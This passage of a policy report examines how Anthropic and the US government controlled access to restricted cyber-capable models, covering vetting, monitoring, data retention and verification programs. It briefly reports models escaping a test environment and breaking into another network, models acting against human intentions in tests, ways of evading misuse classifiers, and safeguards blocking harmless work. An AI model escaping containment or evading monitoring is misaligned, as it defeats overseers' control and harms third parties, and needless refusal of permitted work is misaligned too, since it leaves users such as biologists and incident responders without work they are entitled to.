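Lutnick also had a possible reason to use his reserved power that summer. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions, from "very low" to "low", because of recently disclosed incidents involving the models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. Lutnick could have cited those incidents as changed circumstances, but by the beginning of September he was praising the company.

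The other pledges are harder for outsiders to check. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested the new model's ability to do AI research, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic gave the government early access, as it had pledged. The pledge of computing power is even harder to check because Anthropic never said how much it would provide.

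## How use of Mythos was monitored

Anthropic did most of the monitoring of Mythos 5. It checked organizations before giving them access, and its automated systems then examined their prompts and the model's responses. The government saw much less and relied mainly on Anthropic to report problems.

| Stage | Who watched | What they could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Anthropic, in consultation with the government | An organization's identity, work and security | Refuse access |
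| During use | Anthropic's automated systems, and a few staff when those systems raised a flag | Prompts and answers from the past 30 days | Investigate, then limit or end access |
| Oversight of Anthropic | The Commerce Department and other agencies | Whatever Anthropic reported, and their own tests of the models | Take an organization off the list, or require licenses again |

### Checks before access

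Project Glasswing's security requirements are not public. Anthropic mentioned them when it expanded the program on June 2 but did not list them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) referred to "strict security control requirements" for new members, again without details.

The best clue dates from October 6, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security teams models with fewer cyber safeguards. Glasswing members would move to the program's top tier, Specialized Access, according to a note of that date in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Applicants for this tier must attest to a list of security controls, which appears in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

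- logins that resist phishing, with single sign-on and company accounts
- new API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days
- devices that the organization manages and protects against malware
- controls on outgoing network traffic
- background checks

At most 25 people per organization can use this tier, and all of them must belong to the team named in the application. Anthropic published these rules after four more months of experience, so it may have required less in June.

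Most of these controls stop outsiders from using a partner's account. For example, a stolen API key works for a week at most. Only the background checks concern employees' character, and a clean record is weak evidence of how someone will behave in the future. Anthropic also has to take an organization's word for some of this, although it says it reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government.

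### The unauthorized access in April

Vetting partners does not stop people from getting the model another way. In April, a small group from a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's source showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. According to Fortune (2026), one member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when the story came out two weeks after the announcement.

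According to these reports, the weak point was among Anthropic's own suppliers, not its Glasswing partners, so Anthropic could have vetted every partner perfectly and still had this problem. Annex A, a list of approved organizations, likewise could not stop anyone else from getting hold of Mythos 5.

The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity. That is reassuring, but it may also explain why their access lasted so long. A system that looks for attacks is unlikely to flag unauthorized users who ask harmless questions. Anthropic would have had to notice that the wrong people were using an account.

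### Monitoring during use

Anthropic was already monitoring partners' use of Mythos Preview in April. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's technical report about the model, Anthropic used classifiers to detect activity ranging from writing computer worms to looking for vulnerabilities. The categories were much like those it later used for Fable 5. The classifiers did not block this activity because Anthropic had given the model only to trusted defenders.

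Glasswing members had the model so that they could look for vulnerabilities, so the classifiers must have flagged a great deal of legitimate work. Anthropic could learn little from such a flag except that a partner was doing its job.

On June 9, with the launch of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that it or a cloud provider keep all prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Some business customers had previously had zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic discards prompts and answers instead of storing them. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* ruled this out wherever customers could use either model, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. (Anthropic uses "Covered Models" for any model it puts under this policy, and the list has since grown to six.)

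The rule applied to every platform, but Anthropic did not hold all the data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Amazon keeps the data from customers of Bedrock, its cloud service for using AI models, and Google keeps the data from its equivalent service.

Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything except safety. By default, its employees cannot read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when automated systems have flagged it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

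### Why Anthropic keeps the data

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. This is mainly a danger for Fable 5, since Mythos 5 partners had no cyber classifiers to get past. Anthropic's other examples, espionage by governments and extortion using stolen data, apply to both models.

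Anthropic can detect some misuse of Mythos 5 only if it keeps earlier requests to compare with later ones. For example, someone at a partner organization might ask on Monday what software a server is running, on Wednesday for flaws in that software, and on Friday for a program that exploits one of them. A professional hired to test the server might make the same requests, but making them about 12 unrelated companies in three weeks starts to look like a criminal campaign.

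Mythos 5 would have answered the last of these requests, which Fable 5's classifiers would probably have blocked. With Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore had to rely much more on finding misuse afterwards and cutting off the account, by which time the user might already have a working exploit.

Stored data can't show whether a user has permission any better than a classifier can. A patient attacker could also spread the work over three months, so that Anthropic would delete its data on the early steps before the later ones aroused suspicion.

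### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and the exceptions

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to let Anthropic keep their data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic offered them on September 1. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still examine a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials. The systems send their warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

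Customers gain privacy but take on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a customer now has to find its own staff to handle the alerts. Those staff may do this better than Anthropic's reviewers, because they can find out whether a colleague had permission to test a system. But the arrangement works badly if the organization itself is misusing the model, because the alerts go to that same organization.

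The system was still not generally available in early December. In the meantime, Anthropic has let some customers go back to zero retention. In September, this exception covered only eligible customers' use of the Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it now extends to Mythos 5.2, the latest restricted model, for eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention.

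This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for keeping data. Anthropic wrote in the September announcement that analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding it immediately was "not sufficient". That is roughly what happens for customers with zero retention until the new system arrives.

The exception applies to verified organizations, many of which probably have large security teams of their own, and this lowers the risk. Anthropic can also end a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The November version of *Covered Models* reserves Anthropic's right to withdraw the similar exception for Fable models in response to misuse. But Anthropic has to discover misuse before it can respond, which is harder without stored data.

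The Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated flags. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this review, so for now Anthropic offers the program there only to organizations that are exempt from data retention.

Anthropic has also tried to reduce how much misuse it needs to detect. In August it began letting more customers benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. A customer might receive a list of suggested repairs from a security product but have no way to ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model.

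### What the government could see

The published passages of the June 26 letter, the longest of which appeared in Axios and Semafor, do not require partners to report how they use Mythos 5, though the unpublished parts might.

No later public document clearly adds a monitoring requirement. Anthropic promised on June 30 to report malicious activity and significant jailbreaks, but that promise did not bind its partners. Under the October rules for Specialized Access, the government helps decide who gets access, but the published rules do not let it see anyone's prompts or require regular reports.

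Partners' agreements with Anthropic could contain further duties, but those known from the spring included confidentiality terms that made it harder to share findings. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Becker's Hospital Review said partners had asked for these terms. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the company to reconsider them, and in May it allowed partners to share the threats they found with organizations outside the program. The change did not require partners to tell the government anything.

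Lutnick could remove an organization from Annex A at any time, but no known rule ensured that he would hear of a reason to do so.

### Example: scanning someone else's system

Suppose a security engineer at a bank listed in Annex A asks Mythos 5 on Monday, June 29, to look for flaws in a supplier's payment server without the supplier's permission.

Anthropic's checks before access would not have helped, because the engineer is a real employee with a valid account. The bank has a better chance of catching the scan because Mythos 5, although it runs on remote servers, would probably scan the supplier's server through tools on the engineer's computer. If the bank controls outgoing traffic, it might block or record the scan within minutes and alert its security team. The supplier might also notice the scan and call the bank.

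Anthropic's systems could flag the request almost immediately, but the flag would probably look routine. Even checking whether the bank owned the software would not be enough, because when Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it wanted members to scan open-source software as well as their own, and much open-source software belongs to other people.

If the engineer then asked for an exploit and a way into the supplier's other systems, a reviewer would have more reason to look. Anthropic has published no deadline for such reviews, so one might take hours or weeks. The reviewer would probably have to ask the bank whether the supplier had agreed to the test. If the supplier had not, Anthropic could suspend access for the engineer or the whole bank.

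If nothing flagged the conversation, Anthropic would delete it around July 29. A supplier that discovered the break-in on August 10 would need the bank to have kept its own records.

On the day of the scan, no published term of the approval required anyone to report it to the government, although ordinary laws on reporting security breaches might have applied. From June 30, Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity would cover such a scan if the company found out about it and judged it malicious. Anthropic might reasonably not report an engineer who had typed the wrong address.

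The scan would clearly violate the October rules. The basic approval covers work on an organization's own systems, along with independent bug hunting within the program's rules, but security work for customers needs separate permission.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's systems would still look for misuse such as hacking another company, but the alert would go to the bank, according to The Stack. An honest security team could check with the supplier and stop the engineer the same afternoon. But if the head of that team had ordered the scan, the alert might go no further, and Anthropic might never learn that it had something to report to the government.

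## How approved access differed from general availability

General availability means that a company sells a product to anyone who accepts its ordinary terms, without vetting customers individually. Anthropic released Fable 5 this way on June 9 and again on July 1. Customers had to live in a country that Anthropic serves and pay for their use. Anthropic never sold Mythos 5 this way, even to organizations in Annex A.

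| | Fable 5 on general release | Mythos 5 under the June 26 approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Any paying customer in a country Anthropic serves | Organizations in Annex A and their employees, plus Anthropic's own staff |
| Who decided | The customer, by signing up | Lutnick chose the organizations, and Anthropic could still refuse them |
| Nationality | No check | Foreign employees of listed organizations could use it, but there are no reports of foreign organizations on the list |
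| Cybersecurity safeguards | On | Lifted |
| Biology and chemistry safeguards | On | Apparently on for cyber defenders |
| Flagged requests | Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead | Mythos 5 answered cybersecurity requests itself |
| Data retention | 30 days | 30 days |
| Price per million tokens | $10 for input, $50 for output | $10 for input, $50 for output |
| How access could end | Anthropic could close the account, or the government could step in again | In the same ways, or if Lutnick took the organization off the list |

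At launch, Anthropic said Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and selected biologists would soon get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards. A bank in Annex A could therefore use Mythos 5 to attack its own network, but presumably not to help modify a biological virus.

### The same model at the same price

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and cost the same. Anthropic bills by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The price was double that of Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

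In June, a company outside Annex A therefore couldn't buy access to Mythos 5, however wealthy it was. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) makes a similar point about the biology features of the September models: an organization has to qualify through vetting and can't pay more to unlock them.

The 30-day retention rule also applied to both models, so approved organizations got no extra privacy in return for being vetted.

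### How much the safeguards mattered

For most customers, the safeguards made little difference. In early data that Anthropic published on launch day, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, and the company said Fable 5 was effectively as good as Mythos 5 in those sessions. That share may have fallen after July 1, because the improved classifier flagged more harmless coding requests.

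An average like this also hides large differences between users. An accountant might never have triggered a fallback, while a professional hacker testing a client's network might have triggered one in almost every session. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 a set of hacking tasks with the classifiers set to block requests rather than reroute them, the model made no progress on any of the tasks. The test measured how much the safeguards covered but not how hard they were to evade, because nobody tried to evade them.

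Biologists were badly affected too. Anthropic made Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 for most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones. A pharmacologist who chose Fable 5 in June would mostly have received answers from a model that anyone could already use for half the price. Anthropic narrowed these safeguards in August, and IntuitionLabs reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Total fallbacks fell by 67% in Anthropic's chat app but only 7% on its developer platform, which suggests that most of the biology questions had come from people using the chat app. In September, Anthropic's help pages still advised against using Fable 5 or its successor for professional biology research and drug development.

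By then, according to IntuitionLabs, a notice told the user when a fallback model had answered, and the conversation stayed with Opus until the user switched back. Users could choose to have the conversation pause instead. The classifiers examined attached files and search results as well as typed messages, so a lawyer who uploaded a technical report on a data breach might have triggered them by accident. Developers who built software on Fable had to set up the fallback themselves, or their software would receive a refusal.

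Later test scores show roughly how much the safeguards reduced performance on other technical work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap was larger between the September models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a broader test of command-line work, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%, according to tbreak (2026).

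Security teams gained the most from Mythos. At Booz Allen, a consulting firm that took part in Anthropic's restricted program, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in 12 days. The firm says a review of that size would otherwise have taken a larger team several months, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). An analyst who tried the same review with Fable 5 would have repeatedly triggered its classifiers.

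### Two separate restrictions

In June, two restrictions limited access to Mythos 5, and news reports often treated them as one. Anthropic's own policy was to give Mythos models only to organizations it had vetted, and the government separately required a license for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Anthropic had already reserved Mythos 5 for a select group before Lutnick wrote anything, so the license requirement made no difference to most people who wanted the model. The government did decide which of Anthropic's partners got it back first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) is therefore only partly right in describing the government as having reserved the model for a select group of trusted companies and agencies.

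The government's restriction was the only one on Fable 5, so Anthropic resumed selling the model to the public on July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the restriction by letter. The letter also let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to anyone it chose, but the company still did not want to give it to everyone. Anthropic would have turned away a Fable 5 customer who asked for Mythos 5 on July 2, even though export law no longer required it to.

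The two restrictions influenced each other, however. Even before the order, Anthropic had said it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the government. After June 30, Anthropic could legally have restored the model to every Glasswing partner at once, but it kept consulting officials about the remaining partners.

Neither side has said whether officials were vetoing partners or only advising on them. So if a Glasswing partner in Tokyo was still waiting for access in July, it is hard to say whose decision that was.

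### Access on five dates

Four hypothetical users illustrate the effects of the two restrictions. The first is a US bank that belonged to Glasswing and was listed in Annex A. The second is a US hospital that was in neither. The third is a European agency that had passed Anthropic's checks and was using Mythos Preview by June 9. The fourth is an ordinary subscriber with a paid Claude plan.

| Date | Listed US bank | Unlisted US hospital | European agency in Glasswing | Ordinary subscriber |
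|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| June 13 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| June 26 | Mythos 5, once Anthropic restored it | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| July 1 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| December 5 | Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 through a verification program | Fable 5.2, and can apply for Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2, with no public confirmation of Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2, and can apply for Mythos 5.2 for security work |

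The bank and the agency still had Mythos Preview on June 13, so they were better off than the table indicates. The hospital and the subscriber had to go back to Opus 4.8 or use another company's model.

In June, general availability proved less reliable than approved access. The public lost Fable 5 for almost 19 days, while the government cleared the bank to use Mythos 5 again after 14. On June 26, Anthropic could not say when Fable 5 would return, as Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* noted.

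Subscribers' access also depended on Anthropic's capacity. At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans at no extra cost for 14 days, through June 22, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits. The shutdown took up ten of those days. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it through July 7, and then had to pay separately. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic had not yet restored Fable 5 on those services when it announced the model's return.

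Glasswing added healthcare organizations in June. If the hospital had been a member, it could have had Mythos 5 on June 9, lost access on June 12 and still been waiting to get it back on July 1, despite being American.

Sources disagree about whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access. Enterprise DNA (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the partners that Anthropic added on June 2, but Anthropic's announcement names no new partners. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order. Other reports say ENISA was invited and then turned down.

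These accounts agree that ENISA was offered access, but it may never have used Mythos 5. It would have had only ten days between the June 2 announcement and the order to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

### The wait for foreign partners

On July 2, Chatham House was too optimistic about the timing when it presumed that the EU would now regain access to Mythos. The guess was reasonable, since Anthropic no longer needed a license.

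In August, Anthropic was still working with the US government to expand Glasswing, but its announcement that month gave no date for adding foreign partners. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, tbreak reported that it was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners. Anthropic had said nearly the same about Mythos 5 two months earlier.

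Export law does not explain this delay. Anthropic may have been cautious about foreign partners after the trouble over a South Korean telecommunications company, or officials may have asked it to wait. Some foreign partners may also have quietly regained Mythos 5 by September and lacked only the newer model. Anthropic does not appear to have announced when any of them regained access to Mythos 5.

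Foreign companies may have been able to benefit from Mythos 5 indirectly before then. On August 21, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered this to all Enterprise plan customers and mentioned no nationality requirement in the announcement. The product describes each flaw, rates its severity and suggests a fix, which a person must approve.

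A German manufacturer on the Enterprise plan could therefore probably have had Mythos 5 check its own software in August, and so could the unlisted American hospital. At that time, a German Glasswing partner was still waiting for direct access.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Annex A had no public application process. Anthropic had been planning a more systematic way to grant access since before the order. On June 2, it said it would expand its Cyber Verification Program, which then covered only its weaker Opus and Sonnet models, to include Mythos-level capabilities. A week later, Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios there was no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users.

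Anthropic did not merge Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program until October 6, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The new version of the program has three levels of access. All three include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and future models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Who can apply | Government role |
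|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals, and organizations on any paid plan | None announced |
| Red Team Access | Organizations on the Enterprise plan or Anthropic's developer platform | None announced |
| Specialized Access | Organizations on the Enterprise plan or Anthropic's developer platform | The US government takes part in reviewing applications |

*Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) describes the program as covering security operations, incident response, malware analysis and penetration testing. Applicants have to show who they are and what they do.

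The most striking change is that individuals can now apply. Anthropic's examples are independent researchers, open-source software maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' products in return for rewards. In June, a freelance researcher had no realistic way to get Mythos 5, however skilled or trustworthy, but since October the same person has been able to apply for a more capable model with an ordinary subscription.

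They would not get everything that a Glasswing partner had in June, though. Anthropic adjusts each model's safeguards by level of access, so Mythos with Defense Access presumably refuses more requests than Mythos with Specialized Access. Anthropic's usage policy also applies in full at every level. In June, "Mythos" meant a model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, but what a customer can do with it now depends on the access they are approved for.

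The application itself is fairly simple:

1. The owner or an administrator of an organization's account signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal. Customers who use Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud may have to link that account first.
2. They choose the Cyber Verification Program from a list and apply for the level they need.
3. If Anthropic approves the application, it issues a "grant" to the organization.
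4. The organization assigns the grant to particular workspaces, which are separate areas of its account for different teams or projects.

The last step makes the approval narrower than Lutnick's exemption, which covered every foreign employee of a listed bank. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a grant on the developer platform applies only to the workspaces that the organization chooses. Under the new program, a bank can limit Mythos to its security team and leave everyone else with Fable.

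People who use Claude through another company's coding tool can also apply if that company supports the program. They ask the company for an enrollment link, then apply through the same portal. Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access this way, which makes sense because this top level depends on strict control over who uses the model and from which devices.

Anthropic sorts applicants by account type and work rather than by country, so a European agency can presumably apply like anyone else. To get the access that Glasswing partners used to have, however, it needs Specialized Access. American officials will help review that application, so their objections can affect the outcome without an export order.

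Approval is also of little use to an organization without staff who can use the model. A small water company might qualify for Defense Access but have no one who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm or install a fix without interrupting the water supply. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) launched a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers on-site engineers and threat research as well as its models. The program is for people who defend operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power switches. Anthropic also began offering free security scans to open-source projects. It acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of attacks enough, despite the flaws its partners had found.

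### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic planned from the start to give biologists a separate form of access that kept the cybersecurity safeguards on. A laboratory designing a gene therapy needs to ask detailed questions about viruses but has little need for a model that can break into computers.

By September, this had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which researchers could join only by invitation. R&D World reported that Anthropic had developed the program with the US government and had begun giving selected US organizations access through it. An uninvited laboratory was in much the same position as a hospital outside Annex A had been in June, although no export rule was involved.

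Anthropic has since opened the program to applications, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos through it. Anthropic has said less about its conditions than about those of the Cyber Verification Program. It is also unclear whether officials review individual applications or only helped design the program.

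Splitting access by field improves on the June approval, which did not distinguish between uses. A vaccine maker that also wants to test its own network can now request each kind of access separately, and Anthropic can grant one without the other.

### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has released two versions since Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Each came out on the same day as a Fable model built on the same underlying model, so the public gets most of the improvements when the vetted organizations do.

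The prices have stayed equal too. Anthropic kept the June prices for the 5.1 models but charged 75% less for rereading text a model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The 5.2 models both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or twice that in fast mode.

The gap in safeguards has narrowed a little. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Fable 5's had. By November, flagged biology questions went to the newer Opus 5, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still listed Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity. Programmers therefore have less reason to want approved access than they did in June, but penetration testers still need it.

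Mythos has meanwhile become much better at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities without being told where they are, the score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%. Anthropic has opened its restricted models to many more applicants while making them more dangerous if misused. It is relying on its vetting and on the different safeguards at each level of access to offset the added risk.

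On November 30, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive US government work. Security teams in the US public sector can apply for it through the Cyber Verification Program. It is the first version of Mythos on any cloud service that they can use with data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules on exporting military technology.

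In June, Lutnick had wanted to keep foreigners away from the model itself, whereas US citizens operate the GovCloud service to keep foreigners from seeing the customer's data, which might include the design of a weapon. A government team could choose this service even if Mythos were on sale worldwide.

With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, the cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored higher on both cybersecurity tests than Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, but security teams need approval to have them reduced. If Lutnick wrote another letter that named only Fable and Mythos, as he did in June, it would not cover a public model with greater underlying hacking ability than Mythos 5.1.

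## Whether the government should choose who gets access

Lutnick's list lost its legal force after four days, but US officials still help Anthropic review applications for the highest level of access to Mythos. Whether they should have that role is therefore still a live question. Lutnick never published a full argument for choosing the recipients himself, beyond his brief mention of "appropriate safeguards". The best case for a government-approved list goes roughly like this:

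1. Mythos 5 runs without cybersecurity safeguards, so it would give attackers serious help.
2. Anthropic's own vetting may fail to keep the model away from hostile states.
3. The government knows things about that danger that Anthropic does not.
4. Defenders need the model too.
5. A limited list that the government approves is therefore better than a complete ban, and better than letting Anthropic choose.

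The first four claims are all at least partly true. They make a good case against a complete ban, but a weaker one against other alternatives to a list. For example, Anthropic could choose its partners under published rules and let officials veto the few that worried them.

### How much Mythos 5 helps attackers

Few of the government's critics deny that Mythos is dangerous. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos and other cybersecurity leaders asked Lutnick to lift the June 12 controls, but granted that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks. Nearly 150 people had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

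The signatories objected that Mythos is not unique. They wrote that many of them use other models for the same work every day, and agreed with Anthropic that other models could reproduce the finding that led to the order. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, cites a British AI Security Institute test in which models attempted a simulated multi-step cyberattack. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in two. A difference of one success in ten tries is very weak evidence that either model is better.

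This objection works better against the order on Fable 5 than against a list for Mythos 5. Other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but they may not be able to match everything Mythos 5 does with its safeguards off. The signatories also have trouble arguing both that attackers can easily replace Mythos and that defenders badly need it. They could answer that even a small advantage matters to someone checking decades of old code, but it would also matter to an attacker reading the same code.

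The objection does show that restrictions on Mythos mostly delay wider access to similar capabilities. The signatories thought Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind the best American ones, and Krikorian names two, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, that came out around the time of the order. Krikorian doesn't claim that either matches Mythos, and accepts that a delay is "worth something". But any list, secret or published, becomes less useful as other models catch up, so the government needs a way to decide when to end it.

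Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation), suggests that before restricting an American model, officials should show that people can't already get the same capability from an open-weight or foreign one. The government would have struggled to show this for the Amazon jailbreak, given Anthropic's account of what other models could do. It would have had a better chance with the full abilities of Mythos 5.

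### Who is better at vetting

Anthropic earns money from every organization it admits, which is a reason not to leave the choice entirely to the company. Reddie warns that the commercial incentives of companies acting as gatekeepers do not always match the public interest.

Anthropic's record of controlling access is mixed. A government-approved list might have kept the South Korean telecommunications company out of Glasswing, but it would not have stopped the group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

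The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that anyone can enforce export controls on a hosted model, partly because an American can ask the model a question and forward the answer to a foreigner. Limiting access to a list of trusted partners reduces the number of people who could do this, but an engineer at a listed bank could still forward a working exploit to anyone.

The government's best argument is that it knows more about the recipients than Anthropic does. An intelligence agency might know that a harmless-looking company has a hidden owner in the Chinese military, which Anthropic could hardly discover from an application form. This supports a government veto over particular names, but it doesn't obviously support having a cabinet secretary pick the whole list, since Anthropic probably knows more about which organizations maintain important software and can use the model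 well.

It is less clear that the government knew more than Anthropic about the models themselves. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the June shutdown began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, and that no independent body publicly validated it. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, but it had completed more than 40 evaluations, so it had some expertise to offer. But according to Krikorian, the administration told its testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order, which left outsiders with no technical findings to check.

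The government also has its own interests. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might not want some foreign defenders to find the flaws it relies on. There is no evidence that this affected Annex A, but an ally left off an American list could reasonably wonder whether it did.

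### The defenders left out

Mozilla's experience is one of the better arguments for giving defenders access. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release, all of which Mythos Preview had found. By late May, however, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs across 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched only 97 (about 6%). Most of these bugs were not working exploits, and Krikorian concludes that the scarce resource is people who can sort and fix them.

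These figures could support either side. If a few partners already find more flaws than anyone can fix, admitting another 100 organizations to look for more might do little good, and keeping the list short would do less harm than critics fear. But the model can also help write the fixes, which would make overworked maintainers the people who need it most, and many of them work outside the United States or for no organization.

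Chatham House argues that cutting off allies, including their AI safety institutes, makes everyone less prepared for a shared emergency such as a financial crash involving AI. The approved organizations were all American, but much of the software they depend on comes from other countries, so a German programmer who fixes a widely used component also protects hospitals in Ohio.

Every list leaves some organizations out, including Anthropic's own, which favored large software makers over small hospitals. Publishing the names would not help those left out. But Lutnick chose to exclude every foreign organization. He could reasonably reply that two weeks gave officials enough time to check well-known American companies but not a South Korean network or an EU agency such as ENISA. That is a decent defense of a temporary measure, but it becomes less convincing the longer foreign partners wait.

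Access decisions also need to be fast, because a hospital under attack can't wait for a cabinet secretary to amend an annex. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3, five Democratic senators described a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The company had to use a Chinese model in its investigation because American models refused too many of its requests. Safeguards caused this problem, not export controls, but it shows why a victim might suddenly need a model with fewer safeguards.

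### Delay and Chinese competitors

Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the June 26 decision "a practical interim step" but said it did not settle how companies could release new models widely, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. She said that the longer companies went without a system for doing this, the more likely China was to catch up.

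This criticism applies more to slow public releases than to the list, since Anthropic never planned to sell Mythos 5 to everyone. A short list might slow Chinese laboratories slightly, because fewer users means fewer chances to copy a model's abilities from its answers.

The senators worried that customers would switch to Chinese models. As evidence, they wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June 12 order. The increase shows at most that investors expected customers to switch, and it could also be explained by the strong new models that Chinese laboratories were releasing around that time.

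In Rasser's more convincing version of the argument, a business can plan for a 30-day review before each launch, but not for the sudden, indefinite loss of a model it already uses. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers and keep the best American models out of critical systems. A stable list with published rules would cause much less of this damage than one that Lutnick could change at any time.

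### The secrecy

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organization, told Reuters that "no one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded." He thought this gave the government too much power and raised questions about the rule of law.

The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a list secret. Attackers could use the names to find accounts worth stealing, and explaining why officials rejected a company might expose an intelligence source. But neither reason justifies keeping the criteria secret. Lutnick could have announced, for example, that an organization must operate critical infrastructure, run background checks on the people who use the model and have no owners in certain countries. An unlisted hospital would then have known whether to apply and what it needed to fix.

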